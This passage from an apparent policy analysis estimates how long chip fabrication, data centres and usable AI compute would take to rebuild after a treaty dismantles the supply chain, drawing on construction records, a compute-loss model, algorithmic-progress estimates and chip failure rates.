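| 5 nm | 1 | 1 | 70 MW |
| 7 nm | 1.4 | 1.8 | 100 MW |
| 16 nm | 3.7 | 5.8 | 260 MW |
| 28 nm | 12 | 12 | 850 MW |

Manufacturers' claims tend to be optimistic, but the chips Nvidia has sold fit the first few rows reasonably well. The A100 of 2020, made on a 7-nanometre process, does a little over half as many operations per watt as the H100. The V100 of 2017, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3, was made on a refined version of the 16-nanometre process and does about 30 per cent as many. Matching one H100 takes roughly three A100s or eight V100s. Some of that gap comes from the H100's better design, which rebuilders could also apply to an older process.

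Even at 28 nanometres, a hundred thousand H100-equivalents would need only about 29,000 wafers, which a plant of the size TSMC planned in Arizona could make in six weeks. Power would be a harder problem, because the chips would draw 850 megawatts, most of what a large nuclear reactor delivers. The builders would also have to connect around twelve times as many chips as they would with H100s. A company competing on price would give up, but a government that expected to build superintelligence first might not.

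The easiest fallback is to make chips without EUV. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, in 2018, used only deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, the generation before EUV, which sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Engineers print each fine layer in several passes, which is slow and ruins more chips. SMIC, the largest Chinese chipmaker, had no EUV machines when it made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, which went on sale in 2023. Huawei's AI chips are made with the same kind of process. ASML planned to make about 130 immersion machines in 2026, twice its planned output of standard EUV machines, and Nikon also makes immersion machines.

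If a treaty required the destruction of every EUV machine but left the 7-nanometre immersion plants alone, chipmakers could rebuild AI chip production by redirecting those plants, probably in a year or less. Matching the performance of EUV-made chips would take about 40 per cent more power and two or three times as many chips.

Closing the 7-nanometre plants too would help less if 14-nanometre plants kept their immersion machines, because those machines can also make 7-nanometre chips. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019. In 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on the market since 2021. SMIC therefore took about two years to get from 14 to 7 nanometres, without EUV and under growing American restrictions.

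To gain more than two years, a treaty has to cover the immersion machines and the plants that use them. One published proposal restricts everything at 28 nanometres and finer. Dismantling plants at that level becomes expensive for other industries, because cars, household appliances and telecoms equipment all use 28-nanometre chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 chart showing 20 manufacturers at the old 130-nanometre generation and only five at 20 to 22 nanometres, so each older generation a treaty covers brings in more companies and countries that have no part in AI.

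It would also make rebuilding take much longer. Chinese companies spent about two decades trying to build their own immersion machine before the *Financial Times* reported, in September 2025, that SMIC was testing one. Two decades overstates the difficulty, because for most of that period Chinese fabs could buy from ASML and had little reason to use a local machine. Even if half of that is a fair figure, the rebuilding time ranges from under a year to about a decade depending on which process is banned, a wider range than any of the construction records gives.

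### If the engineers have scattered too

Besides drawings and patents, chipmakers need tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by working alongside others who already have it and cannot fully write down. The best-known argument that a technology can be lost along with its tacit knowledge is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They interviewed American weapons designers and studied the history of how nuclear weapons spread. They argued that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented, and a country that wanted them again would be partly reinventing them rather than copying them.

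Early nuclear weapons programs offer some evidence that tacit knowledge matters. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and still took four years of all-out effort to test one, a year longer than the Manhattan Project had needed. Britain took more than five, although its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But both countries spent much of that time building reactors and separating plutonium, so much of the delay came from physical production rather than missing tacit knowledge. A well-known experiment also points the other way. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within about three years they had a credible design. They did not have to build it, though, and building is where tacit knowledge would matter most for a lithography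 machine.

Fogbank is a closer parallel because it involved manufacturing. It is a classified material in the W76 warhead, and the United States stopped making it in 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problem had delayed the first refurbished warheads by about a year and cost $69 million. Engineers at Los Alamos later found that the process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the original makers hadn't known about, and that a modern cleaning step was removing it.

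The Fogbank case suggests that lost know-how could slow the rebuilding of chip factories, but also that engineers could recover it. A fab runs on many thousands of settings of that sort, and some of them work for reasons nobody has written down. Yet Fogbank delayed the programme by roughly a year, and the engineers came to understand the material better than their predecessors had. They also had original samples to compare with their own. Rebuilders who found a few old chips and broken machines would have the same advantage.

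The American construction industry is a milder example of skill fading through lack of practice. VerWey counted 55 new fabs in the United States in the 1990s and 22 in the 2010s, while the average building time rose from 665 to 918 days. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* attributes some of the difficulty of building fabs to a shortage of builders with the right experience, after more than 20 years without large-scale fab construction. Permits and more complicated plants must account for some of the extra 253 days, so lost practice lengthened the average building time by less than 38 per cent.

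China's attempt to copy ASML's EUV machines is the most direct evidence of how long such machines take to rebuild. Reuters (2025), in *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips*, reported in December that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. A team that included former ASML engineers had built it by reverse-engineering ASML's equipment, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

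Reuters dated the drive to recruit chip experts from abroad to 2019, so the whole effort would take nine to eleven years if it meets either target date. The account relies on unnamed sources. The team could also buy second-hand parts from older ASML machines and hire people who had recently worked on them, which rebuilders might not be able to do. But it had to work in secret and without Zeiss, whose optics seem to be the main thing it is missing.

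Anyone rebuilding would know, as Chinese engineers do now, that extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography works. ASML did not know that in 2010, when its light source produced one watt and the industry had spent years on rival approaches that failed. The choice of tin, the two laser pulses and the mirror design are now public. Patents describe much of this and expire after 20 years, so after a long pause anyone could use that part freely. This knowledge is the main reason to doubt that a scattered industry would need as long as the first one did.

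A world that has lost its factories, toolmakers and teams, and has no immersion machines to fall back on, would need perhaps ten to fifteen years from the decision to rebuild to reach volume output. Rebuilding would be faster after a brief pause because more of the original engineers could return. If engineers' careers last 35 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 60 per cent would still be of working age after 14.4 years, the average life of an agreement at the breakdown rate used earlier, and 14 per cent after 30 years. If a treaty collapsed in its third year, nearly all of them would still be of working age, with most of their skills fresh, and a government with money could reassemble the teams in months.

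## How long data centres take to rebuild, and how long the whole chain takes

A race also needs data centres to house the chips. The largest AI data centres take roughly one to three years to build, a little less than a chip factory, and a government can build both at once. Data centres therefore seldom determine how long a restart takes. They matter most when the chip factories have survived the pause, or when builders have to use old chip designs that need far more power.

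### How fast companies build them now

The fastest large build on record is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis in 2024. Nvidia, which supplied the chips and the network, reported that the two companies built the facility and the supercomputer in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI had reportedly heard that it would take two years. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* says that xAI put 100,000 H100s into a closed Electrolux appliance factory, so 122 days is the time it took to equip an existing building.

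Sites of about a gigawatt take longer. Epoch AI dates their progress from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* for xAI's second Memphis site, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* for a campus in Indiana and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* for one in Texas. It counts months from the start of land clearing, and its power figures include the computers but not their cooling.

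| Site | Land clearing | First buildings running | Close to a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 16 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

Some of these dates, including the last one for Abilene, are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80 per cent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

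Colossus 2 was quicker partly because xAI again started beside an existing building, and partly because it supplied its own electricity. It installed batteries and put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when each of the three sites would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling. According to Epoch AI's later figures, all three, including Colossus 2, missed the forecast by roughly two to four months. The November forecasts for all the sites Epoch AI tracked ranged from 1 to 3.6 years after the start of construction.

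One such site is about the right size for a restart. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and a chip plant of the size TSMC planned in Arizona could fill it with chips in about six weeks, if memory and packaging kept up. After that, the plant's output would need another such site every six weeks, so a long race would run short of buildings and power even if a short one did not.

### The wait for electricity

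As of 2026, building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). The wait for power is longer, averaging four years according to the property firm JLL.

Companies that don't want to wait for the grid buy gas turbines, but there is a queue for those too. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Bobby Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, wrote in March that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. The US Department of Energy has put the wait at up to seven years. The evidence on transformers is poor. Clean Power Press, an anonymous blog, gives 24 to 36 months for the large units that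 connect power stations to the grid.

Most of this time is spent queueing. According to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that the average turbine wait rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025, and expects it to start falling by 2027. Customers ordered 100 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, up from 58 the year before, and AI data centres are one of the main reasons. A long pause would remove that part of the demand.

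A government could also push to the front of the queue, since one gigawatt is only 1 per cent of what customers ordered in 2025, but it could not easily speed up turbine production. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that the limit is the capacity of the whole supply chain, not demand or capital. POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* traces the shortage to rotor forgings and to the blades in the hottest part of the turbine, which few suppliers can make. So for a single site, two years is a more reasonable allowance than five, and smaller turbines already arrive in 18 to 36 months.

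### If only the chips go

If inspectors remove the chips but leave the halls, cooling plant, substations and grid connections, anyone restarting can skip nearly all the construction work. They would then need to install and connect new racks, which took xAI 19 days. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre, but that includes fitting out the interior, which would already be done in an old data centre.

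Keeping the buildings when the chips are removed would also preserve some of the investment, but only about a third. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $44 billion for each gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware.

Old power connections are valuable even when they were built for something else. OpenAI's planned site at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw on a substation that already serves a Foxconn plant, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Existing connections could therefore help a restart, but during a long pause factories and cities would also want the electricity that idle data centres no longer used, and utilities would be happy to sell it to them. After ten years, a government that wanted to restart might find the data centres still standing but their power committed to other customers. It could take the power back by decree, but that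 would cut off voters and employers.

Demolishing the data centres as well would lengthen the restart considerably if the chip factories were intact and builders had to develop new sites, which take 1.3 to 3.6 years. But builders could easily avoid this by converting any large industrial hall with enough power nearby, as xAI did with an appliance factory, and no treaty will demolish all such halls.

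### Adding up the steps

Some steps have to wait for others, and some don't. Nobody can install chips that do not exist, or train a model on chips that are still in boxes, but a data centre can go up while the chip factory does. So the total is

restart time = the longer of (making chips, preparing a site) + installing + training

The chain ends with a newly trained model about as capable as the best one at the start of the pause. If the pause was preventing something more powerful, the research needed to get there adds further time, though better algorithms could cut that time a great deal.

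In the table, M marks a figure based on dated construction records or observed delivery times, and J marks a judgement. All figures are in years.

| Step | Chips gone, factories intact | Factories gone, toolmakers intact | Whole chain gone, teams scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI chips in quantity | 0.5 (M) to 1.5 (J) | 2 (M) to 4 (M) | 10 (J) to 15 (J) |
| Prepare a gigawatt site meanwhile | 0 (J) to 0.5 (J) | 1.3 (M) to 3.6 (J) | 1.3 (M) to 3.6 (J) |
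| Install the chips | 0.1 (M) to 0.4 (J) | 0.1 (M) to 0.4 (J) | 0.1 (M) to 0.4 (J) |
| Experiment and train | 0.3 (J) to 1 (J) | 0.3 (J) to 1 (J) | 0.5 (J) to 2 (J) |
| Total along the longest chain | 0.9 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 5.4 | 10.6 to 17.4 |

The half-year for making chips in intact factories is Epoch AI's estimate of the delay large buyers faced when Nvidia's supply chain was running. The 1.5 years allows time for production lines that have stood idle to recover their yields. The two to four years for a new fab come from the construction records. Epoch AI allows four to five because it counts permits and other preparation, which a government in a race would mostly waive. The 3.6 years for a site is marked J because it was partly a forecast.

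The training times are all judgements. Anyone content to run an old model unchanged could skip training if a copy survived. The range is wider in the last column because dismantling would also scatter the AI companies' staff.

If the chip factories are gone and every step goes slowly, the four steps sum to 9 years, but the whole rebuild takes 5.4 years because the site is prepared alongside the other work and is ready before the chips. Demolishing the data centres as well as the chip factories therefore adds no time, unless power is scarcer than the table assumes. With today's turbine queue and no way to skip it, the site would take over five years and become the slowest step.

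The low totals assume that every step goes as well as it ever has, which is unlikely. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that between a third and a half of the American data centres planned for that year would probably open late or never. The middles of the three ranges are 1.9, 3.9 and 14 years. With the breakdown rate used earlier and no renewal, the mean delays are 16, 18 and 28 years. If new agreements arise at a rate of 0.1 a year, and each destroys whatever has been built since the last one, the mean delays are 20, 26 and 89 years. Destroying the factories while sparing the toolmakers therefore adds rather little, about two years without renewal. Nearly all the added delay comes from the toolmakers and their people.

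### Do 10 to 20 years hold up?

The table's total of 10.6 to 17.4 years falls within the range given by the commenter who proposed dismantling. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because 10 to 15 of those years are a judgement about chips based on analogies, and the measured steps add little.

The estimate also depends on how much the parties destroy. If 7-nanometre plants with immersion machines survive, the total falls to about 1.5 to 3.5 years. If only 14-nanometre plants survive, it is about 2.5 to 4.5 years. So the estimate holds only if a treaty covers the immersion machines too.

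If chips were made on even older processes, the power shortage would limit how fast data centres could be rebuilt. A million H100-equivalents made on a 28-nanometre process would draw about 8.5 gigawatts for the chips alone. That is nearly four times the planned size of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, which is due in 2028.

The estimate also assumes that the scattered engineers don't come back. If they do, rebuilding the toolmakers takes 5 to 8 years, and the total drops to about 6 to 10. Most of the engineers would still be available if an agreement collapsed early, and at the breakdown rate used earlier, about one agreement in five fails within three years. For those agreements, 10 years is closer to the maximum total than the minimum.

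Finally, the commenter assumes that everyone starts rebuilding at full speed only after the deal has failed. A government that saw the failure coming could spend the last years of the pause training lithography engineers and ordering mirror-polishing equipment for some supposedly innocent purpose. Any time it saved on the slowest chain of steps would shorten the restart by the same amount, and any chips that escaped destruction would shorten it further.

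I think the lower half of the estimate is reasonable if the dismantling was complete and has lasted a decade or more, and the upper half is possible only if something else goes wrong for the builders.

 

### What would speed a rebuild or slow it

Money helps most with construction. Epoch AI cites Colossus as a sign of how far spending and political will can shorten lead times, and suggests that builders could start on permits before they have the funding. A wartime government could go further by running round-the-clock shifts, pursuing several rival designs for each difficult part, and building the fab shell, power plant and data centre before anyone knew whether the lithography machines would work. The table already assumes this overlap. Toolmakers would still have to work through a chain of steps, from polishing equipment to mirrors to finished machines. Extra money does less to speed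 up those steps, as ASML's gradual expansion during the AI boom suggests.

AI might shorten some of those steps by helping engineers with design and process tuning, though Epoch AI calls the effects of automation on lead times very speculative. Dismantling would also remove most of the computers that this AI runs on, so engineers would have less of its help when rebuilding.

Stored equipment would make a much bigger difference. A country that had kept four working EUV machines, with spare parts and a few people who could run them, would need two to four years to build a fab, instead of 10 to 15 to recreate the toolmakers. A treaty could allow such a reserve under joint guard, so that the world could restart once the safety problem was solved. It would then have to prevent the guards from misusing the reserve for as long as the pause lasted.

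Lost suppliers would slow rebuilding. Many of the thousands that ASML relied on would have closed or moved into other work, and they would need a reason to come back. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that in today's boom, the makers of copper wire, turbines and switchgear spread the cost of a new factory over decades, so at normal margins they will build one only if they expect AI demand to last 10 to 30 years. After a pause, few private investors would expect that, because another pause agreement would be possible at any time, so governments would have to pay for the factories or guarantee orders.

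Data centre builders already compete for equipment and skilled labour. In a restart, the United States and China would also compete for the first lithography machines and the few people who understand them. The side that lost out would wait longer, but the leader might not, and the restart time depends on the leader's progress.

Inspection could also slow the leader if it continued after the agreement ended. Building a gigawatt data centre takes a few thousand workers, and its cooling equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A chip factory is at least as hard to hide. Other governments would therefore see a rebuild years before it produced a chip, which would give them time to bargain, sabotage or attack.

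## How surviving chips and better algorithms shorten the delay

Some chips would escape destruction, and researchers would keep finding methods that need fewer of them, so a project might restart on surviving hardware well before a new factory opened. The rebuilding times given so far assume instead that a government restarts with no usable chips and needs as many as it had before.

### A state that loses its chips and keeps racing

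A 2026 quantitative model estimates how far the United States or China would fall behind if a rival destroyed part of its AI hardware. The modeller built it to study whether threats of sabotage could deter a race, but it also estimates how long a sudden loss of compute would delay a country that refuses to stop developing AI.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a target, in effective compute, for the training run that would produce the AI in question. The modeller takes the AI Futures Project's benchmarks for an AI that surpasses human AI researchers and for superintelligence.
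2. Forecast the physical compute. The world total comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, who has worked with the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI's data supply the American share but are sparse on China, so the modeller bases China's share, about 14 per cent, on supply and demand estimates by Zakaria and Corvino. The modeller then cuts this to 9 per cent by the date of the loss, expecting tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access.
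3. Work out how fast algorithms improve, using the AI Futures Project's model of software progress, in which extra compute speeds up research.
4. Remove some of the compute, run the forecast again, and compare the dates on which the developer reaches the target.

Losing existing chips alone hardly changes the date, because factories keep producing more and each year's output is larger than the last. The modeller removed between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's present-day compute and found very little effect. Suppose a country's stock triples every year and it loses 90 per cent overnight. New chips bring the stock back to its old size in seven months. A year after the loss, the country has 70 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had and is about four months behind schedule. After two years it has 90 per cent and is five weeks behind.

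If the country instead keeps its chips but loses the plants that make and package new ones, the longest delay in the model is nearly ten times as long. More than 90 per cent of future compute disappears for years, even though the toolmakers and memory makers survive. Stopping production has the most effect early on, when most of the compute a developer will need does not exist yet, and less effect later, when the developer has installed nearly everything it needs. According to the modeller, the effect levels off at about the time when powerful models start to give visible evidence of the danger, which is when governments would be readiest to act.

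Losing chips and factories together lengthens the longest delay only a little, but the loss stays effective until later. Without the installed chips, the developer depends on new ones again, so the halt in production matters more.

In the most severe case, the country loses 90 per cent of its compute at the outset and then 90 per cent of whatever new compute it brings online each month. This slows development far more, because research has diminishing returns to compute. A developer with plenty of chips can lose many of them without much harm, but each loss matters more as its supply shrinks.

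A government can recover much of the remaining loss by pooling the country's surviving compute. In the model, it gives the leading company nine-tenths of that compute and of all later additions. The company stops serving customers, which had taken 37 per cent of its compute, and puts everything into research. If the company started with an assumed quarter of the country's compute, its research used about 16 per cent of the national total. After a 90 per cent loss, pooling gives it 9 per cent of the old total, so its research compute falls by a little over 40 per cent. If the country loses less than about 82 per cent, the company ends up with more research compute than it had before.

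The modeller finds that pooling nearly cancels the combined loss of chips and factories, and that after smaller losses it can leave the leading company better off. When compute is short, a company can do something similar on its own by moving compute from other uses to training. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, this could let a developer whose total stock is growing more slowly still increase its training compute fivefold a year for one or two years.

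The modeller estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. If the loss comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every case modelled, because by then the algorithms are improving too fast for a hardware shortage to hold them back.

The three-year limit applies only if AI speeds up its own improvement, as the software model assumes. The compute needed for advanced AI is also uncertain, and an estimate that is too low makes any loss of compute look easier to overcome. Forecasts based on such estimates have moved by decades. According to *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

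The modeller also assumes that the government pays whatever is needed to keep construction on its original schedule. Investors would be reluctant to finance data centres that might be destroyed, so a government less willing to pay would fall further behind.

### Why dismantling by agreement could last longer

The strike model's delay of one to five years is far shorter than the 10 to 20 years that the commenter expected from dismantling, mainly because the companies that equip chip factories survive in the strike model, whereas dismantling destroys them too. Based on the construction records, restarting with those companies intact would take 2.4 to 5.4 years, which overlaps the upper part of the strike model's range. This is only rough support, since the model estimates the delay to superintelligence, while the records measure the time needed to recover an earlier position.

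A state that loses its chips also behaves differently in the two cases. In the strike model, it starts rebuilding at once with public money and can put nine-tenths of its remaining chips into one project. Under an agreement, the parties destroy their own hardware, inspectors watch for anyone replacing it, and rebuilding starts only when the agreement fails. The time gained under an agreement is also more useful. The modeller expects an attacked state to move its AI work into protected military facilities and build capabilities for defeating the new threat, which would leave little room for safety research.

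The strike model also suggests a risk in dismantling chips late. If governments wait until AI is about a year from superintelligence and then destroy 90 per cent of the chips, a state that immediately breaks the treaty and uses the remaining 10 per cent might reach superintelligence within three years, without rebuilding anything. A treaty made that late therefore has to control the remaining chips as strictly as it enforces the destruction of the rest.

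*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* presents removing advanced chips and the factories that make them as an alternative to both government surveillance of everyone and letting anyone have dangerous AI. Its case depends on the "scaling paradigm", in which progress comes from trillions of dollars spent on hardware. If better algorithms can replace much of that hardware, dismantling the supply chain gains less time.

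### How fast algorithms improve when compute stops growing

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two ways to estimate the speed of progress from released models. One can measure how much less training compute later models need to reach the same capability, or how much more capable models become with the same training compute.

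*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's results in two years with less than a tenth of the compute. But the estimate comes from a period when compute was also growing very fast, and how long a pause can last depends partly on how much of this progress would continue without that growth.

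The same work argues that most of it would not. The argument is about the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months. The paper's reasoning is that the time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates, it concludes that the growth of one must be proportional to the growth of the other. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

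Taken to its limit, this means that exponential progress would fade under a freeze. Researchers would still find improvements, but each would take longer than the last. The argument assumes that experiments are the only input that matters, and it explicitly rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that they need no additional chips. The strike model's three-year limit relies on that possibility, so the two sources disagree on the point that decides how long a late pause lasts.

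*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives experimental reasons to think that compute drives gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some new methods save a fixed proportion of compute at any scale, while others save more as training runs grow, so some apparent new progress may come from applying a few old discoveries at larger and larger scales. MIT's FutureTech group measured this effect by comparing the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing text. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Under a freeze, training runs stop growing, so gains of this kind stop too.

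*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), however, concluded that language models could keep improving "if compute power were to be frozen tomorrow". It sorted algorithmic improvements by whether they need more compute to be useful, and tested several on small models by counting how many training steps each needed to reach a set level of error. Many of the improvements that did not depend on compute were still worthwhile, though those that did tended to be larger. The experiments used only two sizes of small model because larger ones cost too much, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to frontier systems.

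*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations used in open frontier models under a cap of only eight H100s. This suggests that scarce hardware would not stop research. But the estimate counts a small refinement and the transformer equally, and if the larger gains tend to depend on compute, half of the innovations would bring much less than half of the progress. Companies with large clusters also found out which small-scale ideas worked at full size, which nobody could do under a strict cap.

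The AI Futures Project's timelines model combines these effects. With Kokotajlo's settings, it predicts that an AI able to take over an AI company's coding will arrive in 2030. When one user set growth in training and experiment compute to stop at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039, so the remaining progress took four times as long. The result depends heavily on when growth stops, since the chips already installed keep working. Someone else in the online discussion guessed, without giving a calculation, that ending all chip production worldwide would stretch the remaining time by only 1.3 to 3 times.

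A freeze leaves all existing chips in use, while dismantling would leave few. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* models a tenfold cut in compute. In its equation, the yearly rate of software improvement equals research effort divided by a difficulty term that rises as software improves. Research effort depends almost entirely on experiment compute and very little on human and AI labour. The model assumes that researchers never have to start again from scratch. Restarting would set them back much more if they had little compute, so a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates.

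### Making up for the loss of 99 per cent

If 1 per cent of the world's compute survives, a hundredfold algorithmic gain makes up the loss. With s for the surviving share and a for the yearly gain, the time this takes is

years = ln(1/s) / ln(a)

The delay is 6.6 years if algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, and 17.6 years if they improve by a factor of 1.3. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has observed algorithmic progress after a collapse in compute. The table also covers other shares of surviving chips and, for comparison, the current rate of 3.5 times a year.

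| Share of compute that survives | 3.5× a year (current estimate) | 2× a year (assumed) | 1.3× a year (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 8.8 years |
| 1% | 3.7 years | 6.6 years | 17.6 years |
| 0.1% | 5.5 years | 10.0 years | 26.3 years |

Participants in the online discussion have used similar rates. One commenter assumed software would improve 100 to 1,000 times in a decade, or 1.6 to 2 times a year. Someone replying from the AI Futures Project's side imagined a covert project gaining a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040, or 1.3 to 1.6 times a year.

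Whether even 1.3 is too high depends on how strongly research speed, measured by the logarithm of the yearly gain, responds to compute. The current gain is 3.5 times a year. If research speed is proportional to the cube root of compute, losing 99 per cent of compute reduces the gain to about 1.3 times a year. If it is proportional to the square root, the gain drops to 1.13 times a year and the hundredfold improvement takes 37 years. For the gain to be 2 times a year after such a loss, research speed would have to vary with only about the eighth root of compute, which would mean that experiments hardly matter. The evidence on compute-dependent gains makes that look optimistic, unless AI systems can do much of the research themselves on few chips.

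Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose compute stays fixed and each tenfold improvement in algorithms halves the speed of further improvement. A project whose algorithms initially improve by a factor of 2 a year then needs 14 years for a hundredfold gain, instead of 6.6 at a constant rate. One that starts at a factor of 1.3 a year needs 38 years instead of 17.6. In both cases, the first tenfold gain takes a third of the time.

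Pooling the surviving chips has the opposite effect. No company owned all of the world's chips before the loss, so a project can match the leading developer without matching the whole stock. If that developer had a tenth of the stock and a government puts the surviving 1 per cent into one project, the project has to make up only a factor of ten. This takes 3.3 years with gains of 2 times a year and 8.8 years with gains of 1.3 times, the same as in the table's top row.

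Surviving chips and better algorithms greatly shorten the total delay from dismantling. The earlier estimate was 28 years on average, with the agreement lasting 14.4 years and the restart taking 14. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the chips survive in working order, that algorithms improve at a steady rate during and after the agreement, and that a project needs one more year to train a model once it has enough effective compute. A restart then takes as long as rebuilding the industry or waiting for the algorithms, whichever is shorter.

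| Algorithmic gain during the pause | Mean restart time | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 28 years |
| 1.3× a year | 8 years | 22 years |
| 2× a year | 2 years | 17 years |

The restart is shorter because much of the improvement in algorithms happens while the agreement is still in force. At the breakdown rate used earlier, about 30 per cent of agreements last longer than 17.6 years, and 63 per cent last longer than 6.6 years. When one of those agreements fails, the surviving chips can do as much as the whole original stock could, so nobody has to rebuild a factory before racing. If algorithms become twice as efficient each year, dismantling the entire industry delays a race by about as long as removing only the chips would, by the earlier estimates. To get most of the benefit of dismantling the industry, a treaty would have to slow research as well, or leave far less than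 1 per cent of the chips.

Effective compute is a simplification that probably makes the restart look shorter than it would be. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that also uses effective compute, lists some of the concept's weaknesses. Better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing AI abilities faster than they add new ones. Progress may be faster at some scales than at others, and some training work has to happen in sequence, so extra efficiency cannot speed up all of it. A hundredfold gain might therefore let a small project reproduce the best model from before the pause without bringing it much closer to superintelligence. *GATE* still treats the concept as useful and notes that leading AI companies use it in their planning.

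### How long the surviving chips last

These calculations assume that the surviving chips work indefinitely, but chips in heavy use eventually fail. The usual estimates of their lifetime mix physical failure with obsolescence. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports that Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton and the investor Michael Burry put the realistic life of AI chips at two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. Much of the dispute is about how quickly newer chips make older ones obsolete. Nvidia planned to follow its Blackwell chip with one that it expected to be 7.5 times as powerful, and the analyst Gil Luria said that at that pace chips lose 85 to 90 per cent of their market value in three to four years. If a treaty stops the production of new chips, old ones no longer become obsolete, and only physical failure reduces the stock.

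Estimates of physical failure rates vary widely. A Meta study cited by AFP found an annual failure rate of 9 per cent during work on its Llama models. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, reports that IBM saw failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and that many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. The IBM rates overstate the permanent loss of chips because they cover hardware in general and operators can fix many of the faults. Under a strict pause, though, there may be no vendor left to make repairs.

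Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large research system containing A100s, H100s and a less powerful Nvidia chip. The average time between errors was more than 30 times as long for the chips' memory as for the rest of their hardware. The least reliable part was the GPU System Processor, a small built-in processor. Cui also estimated that a larger system would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to work around failures, or about a quarter of that if each machine were available 99.9 per cent of the time. Most of these failures are temporary interruptions, but they still reduce what a small surviving cluster can do.

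A team without much experience can lose a lot of training time to interruptions. *ReviveMoE* cites the case of Meta, which spent 56 per cent of the training time for its language model OPT-175B dealing with failures. A government restarting with old chips and new staff might lose a similar share.

The next table applies the published rates to a stock that nobody repairs or replaces. The last two columns give the time until better algorithms make up for both the loss of 99 per cent of compute and the later failures. The no-failure row matches the earlier calculation.

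| Failure rate | Chips still working after 10 years | Time to make up the loss at 2× a year | Time to make up the loss at 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.6 years | 17.6 years |
| 9% a year (Meta) | 39% | 7.7 years | 27 years |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 9% | 10 years | about 230 years |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 0.2% | 59 years | never |

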